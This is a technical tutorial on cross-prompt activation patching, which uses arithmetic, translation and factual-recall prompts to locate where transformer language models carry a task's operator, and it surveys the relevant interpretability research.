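# Cross-prompt activation patching: finding where language models hold the operator of a task

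## What is activation patching, and what counts as operator information?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal states of a neural network affect its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves part of its internal state, and copies it over the matching part during a run on a different input. If the output changes, the copied state carried information that affects the output. Since about 2020, researchers have used the technique to look for where language models handle facts, grammatical gender or simple sums. They also use it to look for the operator of a task. A model that answers "6 + 2 =" with 8 and "6 × 2 =" with 12 must hold the difference between plus and times somewhere between reading the sign and producing the number, and patching can help find where.

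### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that take a text (the prompt) and predict what comes next. The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Suppose a model splits "6 + 2 =" into the four tokens 6, +, 2 and =. Each token has a position, and the model turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that many of the early studies used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 1,600 numbers each.

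The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that model. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at "=", it can read from the vectors at "6" and "+" and bring some of their content over. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, so that the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

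$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is what attention contributes and $m$ is what the MLP contributes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote, and information stays in it unless some layer actively removes it. "Activation" is the general word for any internal value of this kind, though in patching work it very often means the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position. For "6 + 2 =" the largest GPT-2 computes 4 × 48 = 192 such vectors.

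In attention, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "+" therefore depends only on "6 +" at every layer, so it cannot contain the answer to a sum whose second number comes later. Only the last position, here "=", has access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls it "the natural locus" for any computation that needs all of the input. In the later layers, the vector at this position may hold the operator, both numbers, the finished answer and a good deal about the layout of the prompt.

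To produce an output, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix (the unembedding), which gives every token $t$ in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit $z_t$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Researchers often work with the natural logarithm of the probability:

$$\log p(t) = z_t - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. A log-probability of 0 means certainty. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.9, its log-probability is about −0.11, and a token with a probability of 0.01 stands at about −4.6.

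### Operators, operands and a patch between two sums

The operator is the part of a prompt that specifies what to do, and the operand is the material to do it to. In "6 + 2 =", the operator is the plus sign and the operands are 6 and 2. The operator could also be a word, such as "sum". The same distinction applies to questions about a text. If a prompt contains a story about Anna taking the train to Lyon, followed by a request to name the city, the story is the operand and the request is the operator. Changing the request to name the person instead changes the answer from Lyon to Anna, while the operand stays the same.

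For example, a researcher can copy a vector from the model's run on a donor prompt, "5 × 3 =", into its run on a recipient prompt, "6 + 2 =". The researcher runs the model on the donor and saves the vector at "=" after, say, layer 20. An ordinary run on the recipient gives 8. The researcher then runs the model on the recipient again, replacing the vector at "=" after layer 20 with the saved one. The remaining layers compute as usual and can still use the 6 and the 2 from the recipient's earlier positions, which the patch does not change.

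If the model still answers 8, the patch transferred nothing that changed the answer. If it answers 15, the patch transferred either the donor's answer or its operator and both its numbers. The most informative result is 12, which comes from applying the donor's operator to the recipient's operands. Neither prompt normally produces this answer, and it is what we would expect if the copied vector supplied "times" while the numbers still came from the recipient.

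Operator information is whatever in the activations determines which operation the model performs, across different operands. This is much narrower than everything that differs between a plus prompt and a times prompt. If the plus sign in "6 + 2 =" is changed to a times sign, the two runs will differ in the later layers because one is about to produce 8 and the other 12. The operator caused that difference, but what differs there is information about the answer. Similarly, if one prompt uses a sign and the other a word, some of the difference between their activations will come from the wording. Much of the trouble with these experiments comes from mistaking such differences for operator information.

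### Why looking is not enough

Copying vectors between runs is a roundabout way to find something out, and there are simpler ones. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property of the prompt, such as whether it contained + or ×. Or one can use the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It takes a vector from the middle of the stack and applies the unembedding to it early, as if the model had to answer at that layer. (The tuned lens, which *MicroLens* (2026) describes alongside it, first applies a correction learned separately for each layer.)

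These methods show that information can be read at some place in the model, but not that the model uses it there. A probe can also do well by memorizing which words it has seen. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task that gives words random labels, but passing it still only shows that the information is readable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy network of three internal units. One unit perfectly encodes the sum of the first two inputs and another perfectly encodes the third input, so a probe would score perfectly on either, but neither unit affects the output.

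The gap also appears outside toy tasks. The same team trained BERT, a Google language model, to judge how one sentence bears logically on another. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location the team examined, but interventions found only a few locations where that relation affected the model's answer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found a similar gap in small transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet deleting the probe's direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random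 link. Further interventions indicated that the model does still use depth to help determine where attention goes.

States can also influence a model's prediction when probes can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such states in the middle layers of vision models that count objects, and final-layer states from which probes could read the count but which had little influence on the prediction. The logit lens can miss information that a model uses, too. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that called for repeating the word "plasma", the word appeared in the lens only in the very last layers, though the model must have carried it in some form all along. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The lens ranks France first and Paris only third for this vector,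 but copying it into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the completion from Rome to Paris.

An operator is hard to read with the logit lens because it need not resemble any word the model is about to produce. Intervening avoids this problem because we change the state and measure how the output changes, which doesn't require us to interpret the state.

### Where the method came from

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to language models. In their analogy, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects their health. Understanding the drug requires separating its direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponds to taking the drug, and a neuron can correspond to the aspirin. Given "The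 nurse said that", their example model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the nurse prompt but set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and recorded how far the ratio moved. This is already a patch between two prompts. Unlike in a drug trial, researchers can run the same model on the same sentence with and without the treatment.

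Geiger and colleagues used the same operation to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They called it an interchange intervention, which Geiger had developed with Richardson and Potts in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). For example, a network might add three numbers by adding the first two, storing their sum at some location, and then adding the third. To test this hypothesis, they would run the network on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite that location with its state from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, not the 6 or 15 that the two inputs normally give. The hybrid answer in operator experiments follows the same logic.

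The best-known early application is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and which uses a single prompt. They ran GPT-2 on a factual statement, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one state from the clean run at a time. On average across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. From this and related tests, they concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

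Later work casts some doubt on that conclusion as a claim about one place. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP experiment and found that the middle-layer peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a second real prompt. A more recent study reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026).

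Activation patching has several other names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, and advises against "causal tracing" because some authors use it only for the noise method. Authors also call the donor prompt the source, and the recipient prompt the target, the base or the destination. "Clean" and "corrupted" are less helpful terms because either prompt can be the donor.

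### Choosing what differs

The choice between noise and a second prompt matters more than the name of the method. Noise destroys everything the noised tokens contributed, and it may also push the model into states that no real text produces. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in a task about keeping track of names, where an attention head that normally helps the model appeared to hurt it under noise. Noise also provides no alternative answer to look for. Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", for example, doesn't specify another city. A second meaningful prompt has its own answer, and the experimenter decides how it differs from the first.

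Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations behind that completion reflect many facts about the prompt at once, among them that it is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Which of these a patch traces depends on the other prompt:

| The two prompts | What differs | What patching can trace |
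|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" | the landmark | the operand, and the recall of facts about it |
| "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" | the language | where the model represents the language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the same words with "country" in place of "city" | the requested attribute | the operator |

Activation patching can't detect what the two prompts have in common. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them can find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not the ones that register that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. Finding where a model holds the operator therefore requires prompts with different operators.

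Varying the request is not enough, because the city and country prompts also have different answers. A patch that turns "Rome" into "Italy" could have carried either the request or the answer. A donor prompt that asks for the country of the Louvre separates the two. Its own answer is France, so "Italy" could only come from combining its request with the recipient's landmark.

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) shows that the two possibilities can be only one layer apart. Its prompts state a rule (output "dog" if a number is greater than 5, otherwise "cat"), give eight examples and end with a new number. In the recipient, the number is above 5 and the answer is "dog". In one donor, the number fails the test but the rule has the two words swapped, so the answer is also "dog". Thavarasa and Sukumar copied this donor's vector at the last position into the recipient, one layer at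 a time, in Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. At layers 20 to 22, the patch changed the answer to "cat" in at least 97% of cases, although both prompts on their own give "dog". The vector carried "the test failed", and the recipient's own rule turned that into "cat". The effect vanished at layer 23, because from there on the copied vector carried the answer word. The outcome of a test is not an operator, but the same caution applies to operators, because a patch at the same position can move a different kind of information one layer later.

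## How is an activation moved from one prompt to another?

In this example, the donor prompt is "7 × 3 =" and the recipient prompt is "6 + 2 =". The prompts have different operators and no numbers in common, and a model that can do the arithmetic answers 21 and 8. Heimersheim and Nanda describe six steps for patching, and an experiment on operators follows nearly the same ones. In the version below, $D$ is the donor, $R$ is the recipient, and $h_t^{(L)}(D)$ is the residual-stream vector at position $t$ after layer $L$ in the donor's run.

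1. Choose many pairs of prompts like this one, and keep those in which the model answers both prompts correctly without any patch.
2. Run the model on $D$ and save $h_t^{(L)}(D)$ at the chosen position for every layer.
3. Run the model on $R$. When the run reaches layer $L$, overwrite one vector: $h_t^{(L)}(R) \leftarrow h_t^{(L)}(D)$.
4. Let the layers above $L$ compute as usual.
5. At the last position, record the log-probability of each candidate answer.
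6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every $L$, and average over the pairs.

For a model with 32 layers, each pair takes one ordinary run on each prompt and 32 patched runs.

The filter in step 1 keeps the model's ordinary mistakes out of the results. Yan (2026) used it for three-digit additions in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, where it removes few prompts because Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model, gets about 99% of them right. It removes many more on other tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the similar Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with counts of up to twenty-four months. The model answered 65% of them correctly.

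Testing the hybrid prompt, here "6 × 2 =", is also useful because a model that can't multiply 6 by 2 won't answer 12 under any patch. Llama answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when the count ran past December. Llama could therefore give the wrong answer for a hybrid that runs past December even if the patch moved exactly what it should.

A patch can also make the model produce something unrelated to either prompt. To exclude such cases, Thavarasa and Sukumar count a changed answer only if the two candidate answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

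### Four answers to watch for

If the patch replaces the vector at "=", an answer of 8 still means that nothing relevant moved, and the hybrid answer 12 still suggests that the operator moved. An answer of 21 could mean that the patch moved either the donor's whole problem or its computed product. The fourth possible answer is 10, the reverse hybrid, which combines the donor's operands with the recipient's operator (7 + 3).

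Feucht and colleagues set up their month questions in this way. If the donor is "three months after January" (April) and the recipient is "one month after July" (August), applying the donor's count to the recipient's month gives October, and applying the recipient's count to the donor's month gives February. A count of months works much like an operator ("add three"), though it isn't quite one. In the weekday version, they copied the whole vector at the last position after layer 15 from prompts like "two days after Monday" into prompts like "five days after Thursday". The model gave the hybrid answer (here Saturday, two days after Thursday) in 81% of cases.

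They could not get the opposite hybrid at the last position, with the donor's day and the recipient's count. They attribute this to the count reaching that position first, so that any vector there containing the day already contains the count. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result for translation in Llama 2 7B, where the operator is the output language and the operand is the word to translate. In one example, the donor translates "book" from German into Italian, and the recipient translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. Depending on the layer, the patched model mostly produced "lemon" in Chinese, "lemon" in Italian or "book" in Italian, but not "book" in Chinese.

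For the sums, this means 10 should be rare at "=" if the operator arrives there before the operands. If the operands arrive first, 12 will be missing, even in a model that holds the operator at "=". So a missing hybrid answer may reflect only the order of arrival.

The four answers must also be four different tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, which is one reason Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*. A model that writes numbers digit by digit would begin both 10 and 12 with "1", so a rise in the log-probability of "1" would not show whether the patch had moved the operands or the operator.

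Different outcomes can easily give the same answer by accident. With "9 × 3 =" as the donor, moving the operands gives 9 + 3 = 12, which is also the hybrid answer, 6 × 2. With "2 + 2 =" as the recipient, the hybrid answer, 2 × 2, equals the recipient's own answer. Even with the pair used here, if only one operand moved, we could not tell which, because 7 + 2 and 6 + 3 are both 9.

With words, the same problem concerns the first token of each possible answer. Dumas and colleagues count synonyms as correct and require that no two of the answers they track share a starting token. Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026), in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, found an extreme case in Bengali. Most Bengali letters begin with the same two bytes, which their tokenizer encodes as a single token, so most Bengali words start with the same token. Only 6.8%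 of the possible word pairs passed the test, against 97% in Japanese. They had to reuse Bengali words to fill their sample, so the Bengali results are based on a narrower vocabulary.

### When donor and recipient share operands

If the donor is "6 × 2 =", which changes only the sign, the hybrid answer, 6 × 2 = 12, is the same as the donor's own answer, so the two can't be told apart from the output. The advantage of this donor is that the prompts differ in only one token and line up perfectly.

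| What the patch moves | Answer with donor "7 × 3 =" | Answer with donor "6 × 2 =" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that matters | 8 | 8 |
| the operands only | 10 | 8 |
| the operator only | 12 | 12 |
| operator and operands, or the finished answer | 21 | 12 |

When both prompts have the same operands, a switch from 8 to 12 is as ambiguous as the switch from "Rome" to "Italy" in the Colosseum example, because the patch could have carried either the operator or the finished answer. This is a serious flaw at the last position, where we would expect the finished answer to appear eventually. It matters less at the operator sign, because the ambiguity begins at the second operand, which the model hasn't read yet.

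Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used a shared-operand design with three Llama models. One of their prompts contains a short record (glyph: sigma, fruit: orange) and then asks for the glyph. The donor contains the same record but asks for the fruit, and a patch succeeds if the answer changes from "sigma" to "orange". Patches at the word naming the requested item succeeded from the earliest layers up to a certain depth and then mostly stopped working. Patches at the last position had almost no effect until about that depth and some effect after it. They interpret the later effect as the instruction reaching the last position, but the results would look the same if the answer "orange" had reached it instead.

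In these prompts, even a patch at the requested word is ambiguous, because the record comes before the request. By the middle layers, the vector at "fruit" could already contain "orange" from the record. The paper's control patch, at tokens inside the record, never changed an answer, but it couldn't have, because those tokens precede the request and their vectors are therefore identical in both runs. A donor with a different record, such as `glyph: omega` and `fruit: mango`, would restore the four outcomes. "Orange" would then mean that the patch moved the request without the record, and "mango" that it moved either both or the finished answer.

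### At the sign, at the last position, or between them

A patch can replace the vector at the operator token, at a later token, or at the last position. The transformer's architecture fixes the results of patching before the first layer and after the last, so we learn about a particular model only from the layers in between. Before the first layer, the vector at "×" contains little more than the token itself, so copying it over "+" amounts to typing a different sign, and the model should answer 12. After the last layer, the vector at the sign no longer affects the output, so the answer must be 8. At "=", both prompts have the same token, so a patch before the first layer changes nothing and the model answers 8. A patch there after the last layer replaces everything the model uses to produce its output, so the answer must be 21.

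The position of the patch also affects what else moves with the operator. After a few layers, the vector at "×" may contain information about the 7 before it. A patch at the second number moves the donor's 3 along with anything that position has picked up from the sign. The model then outputs 9 (6 + 3) if only the number moved, or 18 (6 × 3) if the operator moved too.

A patch at the operator token stops working once later positions have their own copies of the operator. Suppose the model copies the operator from "+" to "=" at layer 14. If a researcher replaces the vector at "+" after layer 20, the vector at "=" already contains "plus", and later layers don't need the one at "+". The model still answers 8, although the replacement vector may clearly encode "times". Feucht and colleagues saw this with the starting day in the weekday questions. Patching at the day's position lost its effect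 between layers 15 and 17, which suggests that layer 18 copies the day to the last position. The failure shows when other positions stopped depending on the token, but it is little evidence of what the token's vector still contains.

After a patch at the last position, later layers can add the recipient's operator back. Suppose the model moves the operator to "=" gradually, over layers 12 to 16, and the patch replaces the vector there after layer 13. The new vector holds some of "times", but the recipient's plus sign is still in the prompt, and layers 14 to 16 add "plus" from it to the patched vector. The model may then answer 8. It would also answer 8 if the donor's vector had contained no operator after layer 13, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the answer alone.

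In Yan's addition experiments, copying the last position's vector transferred the donor's sum in 0% of cases up to layer 16 and in 100% from layer 17 on. Copying the vectors at all the other positions instead succeeded about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and almost never after that. When Yan switched off attention in every layer from 18 upward, the model still answered at least 99.9% of its test sums correctly, so by then the last position needed no more information from the others. Both prompts in each pair were additions, so the experiment locates the numbers being added and their sum, but not the operator.

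In other settings, patching one position does almost nothing, even at a late layer. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) adds a trained prefix to logic problems, which changes the model's verdicts, and then copies in vectors from a run without the prefix. In one group of 24 cases with a Gemma model, at the latest layer tested before the final one, copying the vector at the answer token alone undid about 1% of the change, while copying the vectors at all the prompt's tokens undid 79%. Later layers could still attend to the original prefix, which may explain why the single-token patch did so little, but the experiment does not establish this.

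A researcher can test for rereading by blocking attention from one token to another. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes how to do this in a model that handles both images and text. Attention gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights with a softmax, so setting a score to the most negative value available makes the weight practically zero. For the sums, a researcher could patch "=" and then block it from reading "+" in all later layers. If the model answers 12 with the block and 8 without it, the recipient's own sign was undoing the patch. The test is not conclusive, because the 2 comes after the plus sign and may hold a copy of it, and "=" still needs to read the 2. The study also freezes chosen states by recording them in the recipient's ordinary run and writing them back during the patched run. If a researcher replaces the sign and freezes the 2 this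 way, any remaining effect reached "=" without passing through the 2.

### One layer, or every layer from L upward

The algorithm above replaces one vector at one layer. Some researchers instead overwrite the same position at layer $L$ and at every layer above it:

$$h_t^{(l)}(R) \leftarrow h_t^{(l)}(D) \quad \text{for all } l \geq L$$

Dumas and colleagues patched every layer from a start layer onward when they moved a word to be translated. Information about the word appeared to reach the last position over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. A start-layer patch keeps the donor's vector at the word in each of those layers, whereas after a one-layer patch the recipient's context keeps modifying the patched vector. The method would be useless at the last position because it always replaces the final vector too, so the model would give the donor's answer, 21, whatever the start layer.

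Wang and colleagues used this method in November 2026 to compare 24-layer language models they had trained. Some of the English training documents began with a one-sentence summary in another language, and the team wanted to know whether these summaries led the models to represent word meanings in a form shared between the two languages. Their test follows Dumas and colleagues and *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to a multilingual model at successive stages of training.

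In one example, the donor prompt gives five examples of copying Japanese words and ends with the Japanese word for "cat". The recipient gives five examples of translating from Japanese into English, followed by the Japanese word for "region" and the start of an answer. Wang and colleagues overwrite the activations at the last token of the recipient's word with the donor's, from layer $j$ to the top. If the model answers "cat" in English, it has applied the recipient's operator (translate) to the donor's operand, since the donor's own answer would be the Japanese word. This result corresponds to 10 in the sums, not to 12.

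When patching started at layer 0, this example produced "cat", and when it started at layer 16, it produced "region". Across 768 pairs from Japanese into English, the model trained with summaries gave the hybrid answer in 58.8% of cases, averaged over start layers 0 to 14. The rate was 39.8% for a model trained without summaries and 37.2% for one trained on the same summaries as separate documents. All three models rarely gave the hybrid answer at late start layers. In this kind of test, the success rate falls once the rest of the network has finished taking information from the patched position, so the drop marks the end of the transfer, not the layer where the meaning first forms.

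Chowdhury and colleagues' August 2026 study of number sequences moves something closer to an operator. The donor is a list of 29 numbers in which the steps between numbers eventually repeat. In one list, 411 is followed by 417 and 409, steps of +6 and −8. Much later, 444 is followed by 450, another step of +6, so the model should subtract 8 and continue with 442. The recipient is a list containing only 100. If a patch moves only the step of −8, the model should answer 92.

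They overwrote one position at a time, from a chosen layer to the top. They also replaced the final token's queries, the vectors that determine where attention looks, from the next layer upward. The test could hardly work without this second change, since nothing in a row of identical numbers directs attention to the right position. Over 100 sequences, with start layers from 14 on, the probability of the hybrid answer rose sharply at one position, the earlier number where the needed step had occurred (409 in the example). That is good evidence that the model can take a step from one list and add it to a number from another. However, because the queries came from the donor, the result doesn't show that the model would find the step without them when running on the recipient prompt.

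Chowdhury and colleagues also patch the upper layers because later layers might otherwise suppress the inserted signal as noise. But starting the patch at an earlier layer, which replaces more of the run, worked less well in their experiment. They attribute this to interference between the donor's and the recipient's representations. Overwriting more layers therefore does not reliably strengthen the effect, and it makes it harder to tell which layers mattered.

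### The whole stream or one contribution to it

A residual-stream patch moves everything that has accumulated at a position. At "=", where both prompts begin with the same token, the difference between the two vectors is the sum of everything the layers have added differently so far:

$$h^{(L)}(D) - h^{(L)}(R) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[ a^{(l)}(D) - a^{(l)}(R) + m^{(l)}(D) - m^{(l)}(R) \right]$$

Here $a$ is again the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP. Patching only the attention output at layer $L$ replaces one $a$ term and leaves the other terms up to that layer unchanged. If attention at layer 15 alone brings "times" to "=", this smaller patch could produce 12 while moving less unrelated information. If several layers each bring a part, patching any one of them alone may fail even though the operator reaches "=". An MLP patch moves what one layer's MLP computed at that position,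 which could be part of the answer.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) distinguishes five places to patch in each layer: the stream before attention, the attention output, the stream between attention and the MLP, the MLP output, and the stream after the MLP. It patches the stream at only one position, because replacing the stream at all positions is uninformative. In the sums, replacing all four vectors after any layer would make the rest of the run identical to the donor's, ending in 21.

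Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tests all 1,152 heads of its model one at a time, taking each head's output before the layer mixes them. For its single-head patches, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) instead cuts the attention output into equal blocks after the mixing, so each block contains contributions from every head. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller components once it is clear where to look.

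Papers also number layers differently. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a patch at layer 16 replaces the input to that layer, whereas Yan overwrites a layer's output. The layer number given for the same boundary can therefore differ by one between papers.

### Lining up the tokens

Copying by position assumes that position $t$ plays the same role in both prompts. "7 × 3 =" and "6 + 2 =" line up if the model's tokenizer gives each sign a single token. If "multiplied by" replaces "×", every later token shifts, and copying could overwrite the activation at the recipient's operand with one from the donor's operator. Pola and Balasubramanian avoid this problem by requiring instructions of equal token length.

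Where the lengths differ, the simplest solution is to patch only the last position, as *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Other positions need an explicit match. The notation of Dumas and colleagues allows for this by giving each prompt its own index:

$$h_i^{(L)}(R) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(L)}(D)$$

In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, a prefix of $m$ tokens shifts the whole problem, so token $i$ in one run corresponds to token $i + m$ in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses prompts with fixed section headings. It matches the headings first, then the tokens between them in proportion. This should be adequate for finding the right section of a long prompt, but it seems too rough for an operator that occupies one token, where an error of one position changes what the patch moves.

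In some models, a vector moved to a different position carries its old position signal. This happens in GPT-2, which adds a position signal to the residual stream at the start. Llama models apply position to the queries and keys inside attention, so a moved vector gets its new position there.

Researchers usually make the replacement with a hook, a small function that runs whenever a given layer runs and can change that layer's output. If an answer takes several tokens, the model runs again for each one, and so does the hook. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, where answers can be up to 4,096 tokens long, patches only during the pass over the prompt, because the saved vectors would otherwise also overwrite the activations at every new token. Wang and colleagues do the same with answers of at most ten tokens.

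## How are layer-wise log-probability curves read?

A layer curve plots the log-probability of one candidate answer against the patched layer. Each point comes from the final output of a separate patched run. The point at layer 15 therefore reflects what the model answers after layers 16 and up have processed the donor's vector, whereas a logit-lens plot at layer 15 shows what the model would answer if it stopped there.

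With "7 × 3 =" as the donor and "6 + 2 =" as the recipient, there are four candidate answers, each with its own curve. The table gives three points from each curve, for patches at "=". These log-probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Layer of the patch | 8 (recipient's answer) | 12 (hybrid answer) | 21 (donor's answer) | 10 (reverse hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.1 | −5.0 | −7.0 | −5.5 |
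| 15 | −2.5 | −0.3 | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| 24 | −6.0 | −4.0 | −0.1 | −5.0 |

Raising $e$ to the power of a log-probability turns it back into a probability. At layer 4, the model gives 8 a probability of $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$ and 12 a probability of $e^{-5.0} \approx 0.007$. At layer 15, the probabilities are 0.74 for 12, 0.08 for 8 and 0.05 for 21. At layer 24, the probability of 21 is 0.90 and that of 12 has fallen to 0.02.

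The curves have three phases. A patch at layer 4 changes almost nothing. At layer 15 the model applies the donor's operator to the recipient's numbers, and at layer 24 it gives the donor's answer. The curve for 10 stays low throughout, as expected if the operator reaches "=" before the operands do. The four probabilities add up to about 0.9 at each layer, so the model still puts most of its probability on sensible answers. If they added up to 0.2, the patch would have moved most of the probability to other outputs, and the order of the four curves would mean little. Thavarasa and Sukumar's 0.30 threshold guards against this.

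Equal vertical distances on a log-probability plot represent equal ratios of probability, and a rise of about 2.3 nats multiplies the probability by ten. A rise from −7 to −5 therefore looks as big as a rise from −2 to 0, although the first adds about half a percentage point to the probability and the second adds about 86 points.

### What a rise or a fall means

A rise in the curve for 12 shows that operator information has reached "=" by that layer, but not where the model computed that "×" means multiplication. A patch moves everything accumulated at "=", so if "times" arrived at layer 9, a patch at layer 15 moves it too.

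Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If a researcher patches the neuron's value from this prompt into a run on two random words, the model outputs "Prize". The circuit also needs the head, but the neuron's saved value already reflects the head's output, so the patch works without patching the head.

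The change from one layer to the next is more informative than the height of the curve. Suppose the log-probability of 12 is −4.8 for a patch at layer 13 and −0.5 for a patch at layer 14. Then layer 14 probably brought information to "=" that later layers need in order to multiply. Alternatively, the operator may have arrived earlier, but later layers overwrote it each time with information from the recipient's plus sign, and layer 14 may be the last layer to do so. In either case, the model could have prepared the information much earlier, at the operator sign.

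Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, plotted one such curve for each option in a multiple-choice question. The donor and recipient prompts contained the same question and four options, but the correct option had a different letter in each. They copied the vector at the last position from donor to recipient, one layer at a time. In OLMo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer open model from the Allen Institute for AI, patches before layer 24 shifted the letters' scores somewhat but did not change which letter scored highest. Patches from layer 24 on made the model answer with the donor's letter.

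When the donor labelled its options Q, Z, R and X, the step came at layer 29 instead. It also came at layer 29 when the donor used letters, the recipient used the numbers 1 to 4, and the correct option stayed in the same place. Layer 24 may bring in the position of the correct option, and layer 29 the symbol at that position. Wiegreffe and colleagues consider this explanation, which fits all three results, but they did not test it further. Either way, the layer at which a curve steps up depends on what differs between the two prompts, so the first experiment does not establish that the model chooses its answer at layer 24.

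In a logit lens analysis of the same model, the correct letter's log-probability rose most at layers 26 and 29. The vector could already determine the answer at layer 24, before the lens showed it clearly.

The operator may still be in the vector after the hybrid curve falls. In the invented table, the log-probability of 12 drops between layers 15 and 24 while that of 21 climbs. By then the vector at "=" holds the donor's finished answer, or at least the 7 and the 3 along with the operator, and the later layers no longer use the recipient's numbers. Once 21 is in the vector, we can't tell from the output whether "times" is still there too.

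12 thus leads only in the layers between the two arrivals, and these may be few. In the weekday questions that Feucht and colleagues gave to Llama-3.1-8B, the count of days reached the last position at layer 15 and the answer appeared there after about layer 18. If a model brings the operator and the operands to "=" in the same layer, 12 never leads, and the curves go straight from 8 to 21 even though the vector held the operator.

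### When one position takes over from another

Curves for different positions often cross. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) show this for OLMo-2-13B, a later and larger model in the same family. The donor prompt is "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the recipient has "actor" in place of "linguist". The model has to complete the passive version of the first sentence with the right noun. Zhang and McCoy patched every layer at each of 14 token positions and measured how far the output moved towards the donor's. The patch works at the subject noun in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers.

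Both prompts contain the same request, so this experiment tracks an operand. An operator that moves from its sign to the last position should produce the same pattern, with the curve for "×" starting high and falling while the curve for "=" starts low and rises. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports a similar shift over a much longer distance, in small models that were trained with the help of DeepSeek's R1 and write out their reasoning before they answer. Patching a word in the reasoning that flips the answer stopped having an effect in the later layers, at about the same depth where patching the last tokens before the answer began to work.

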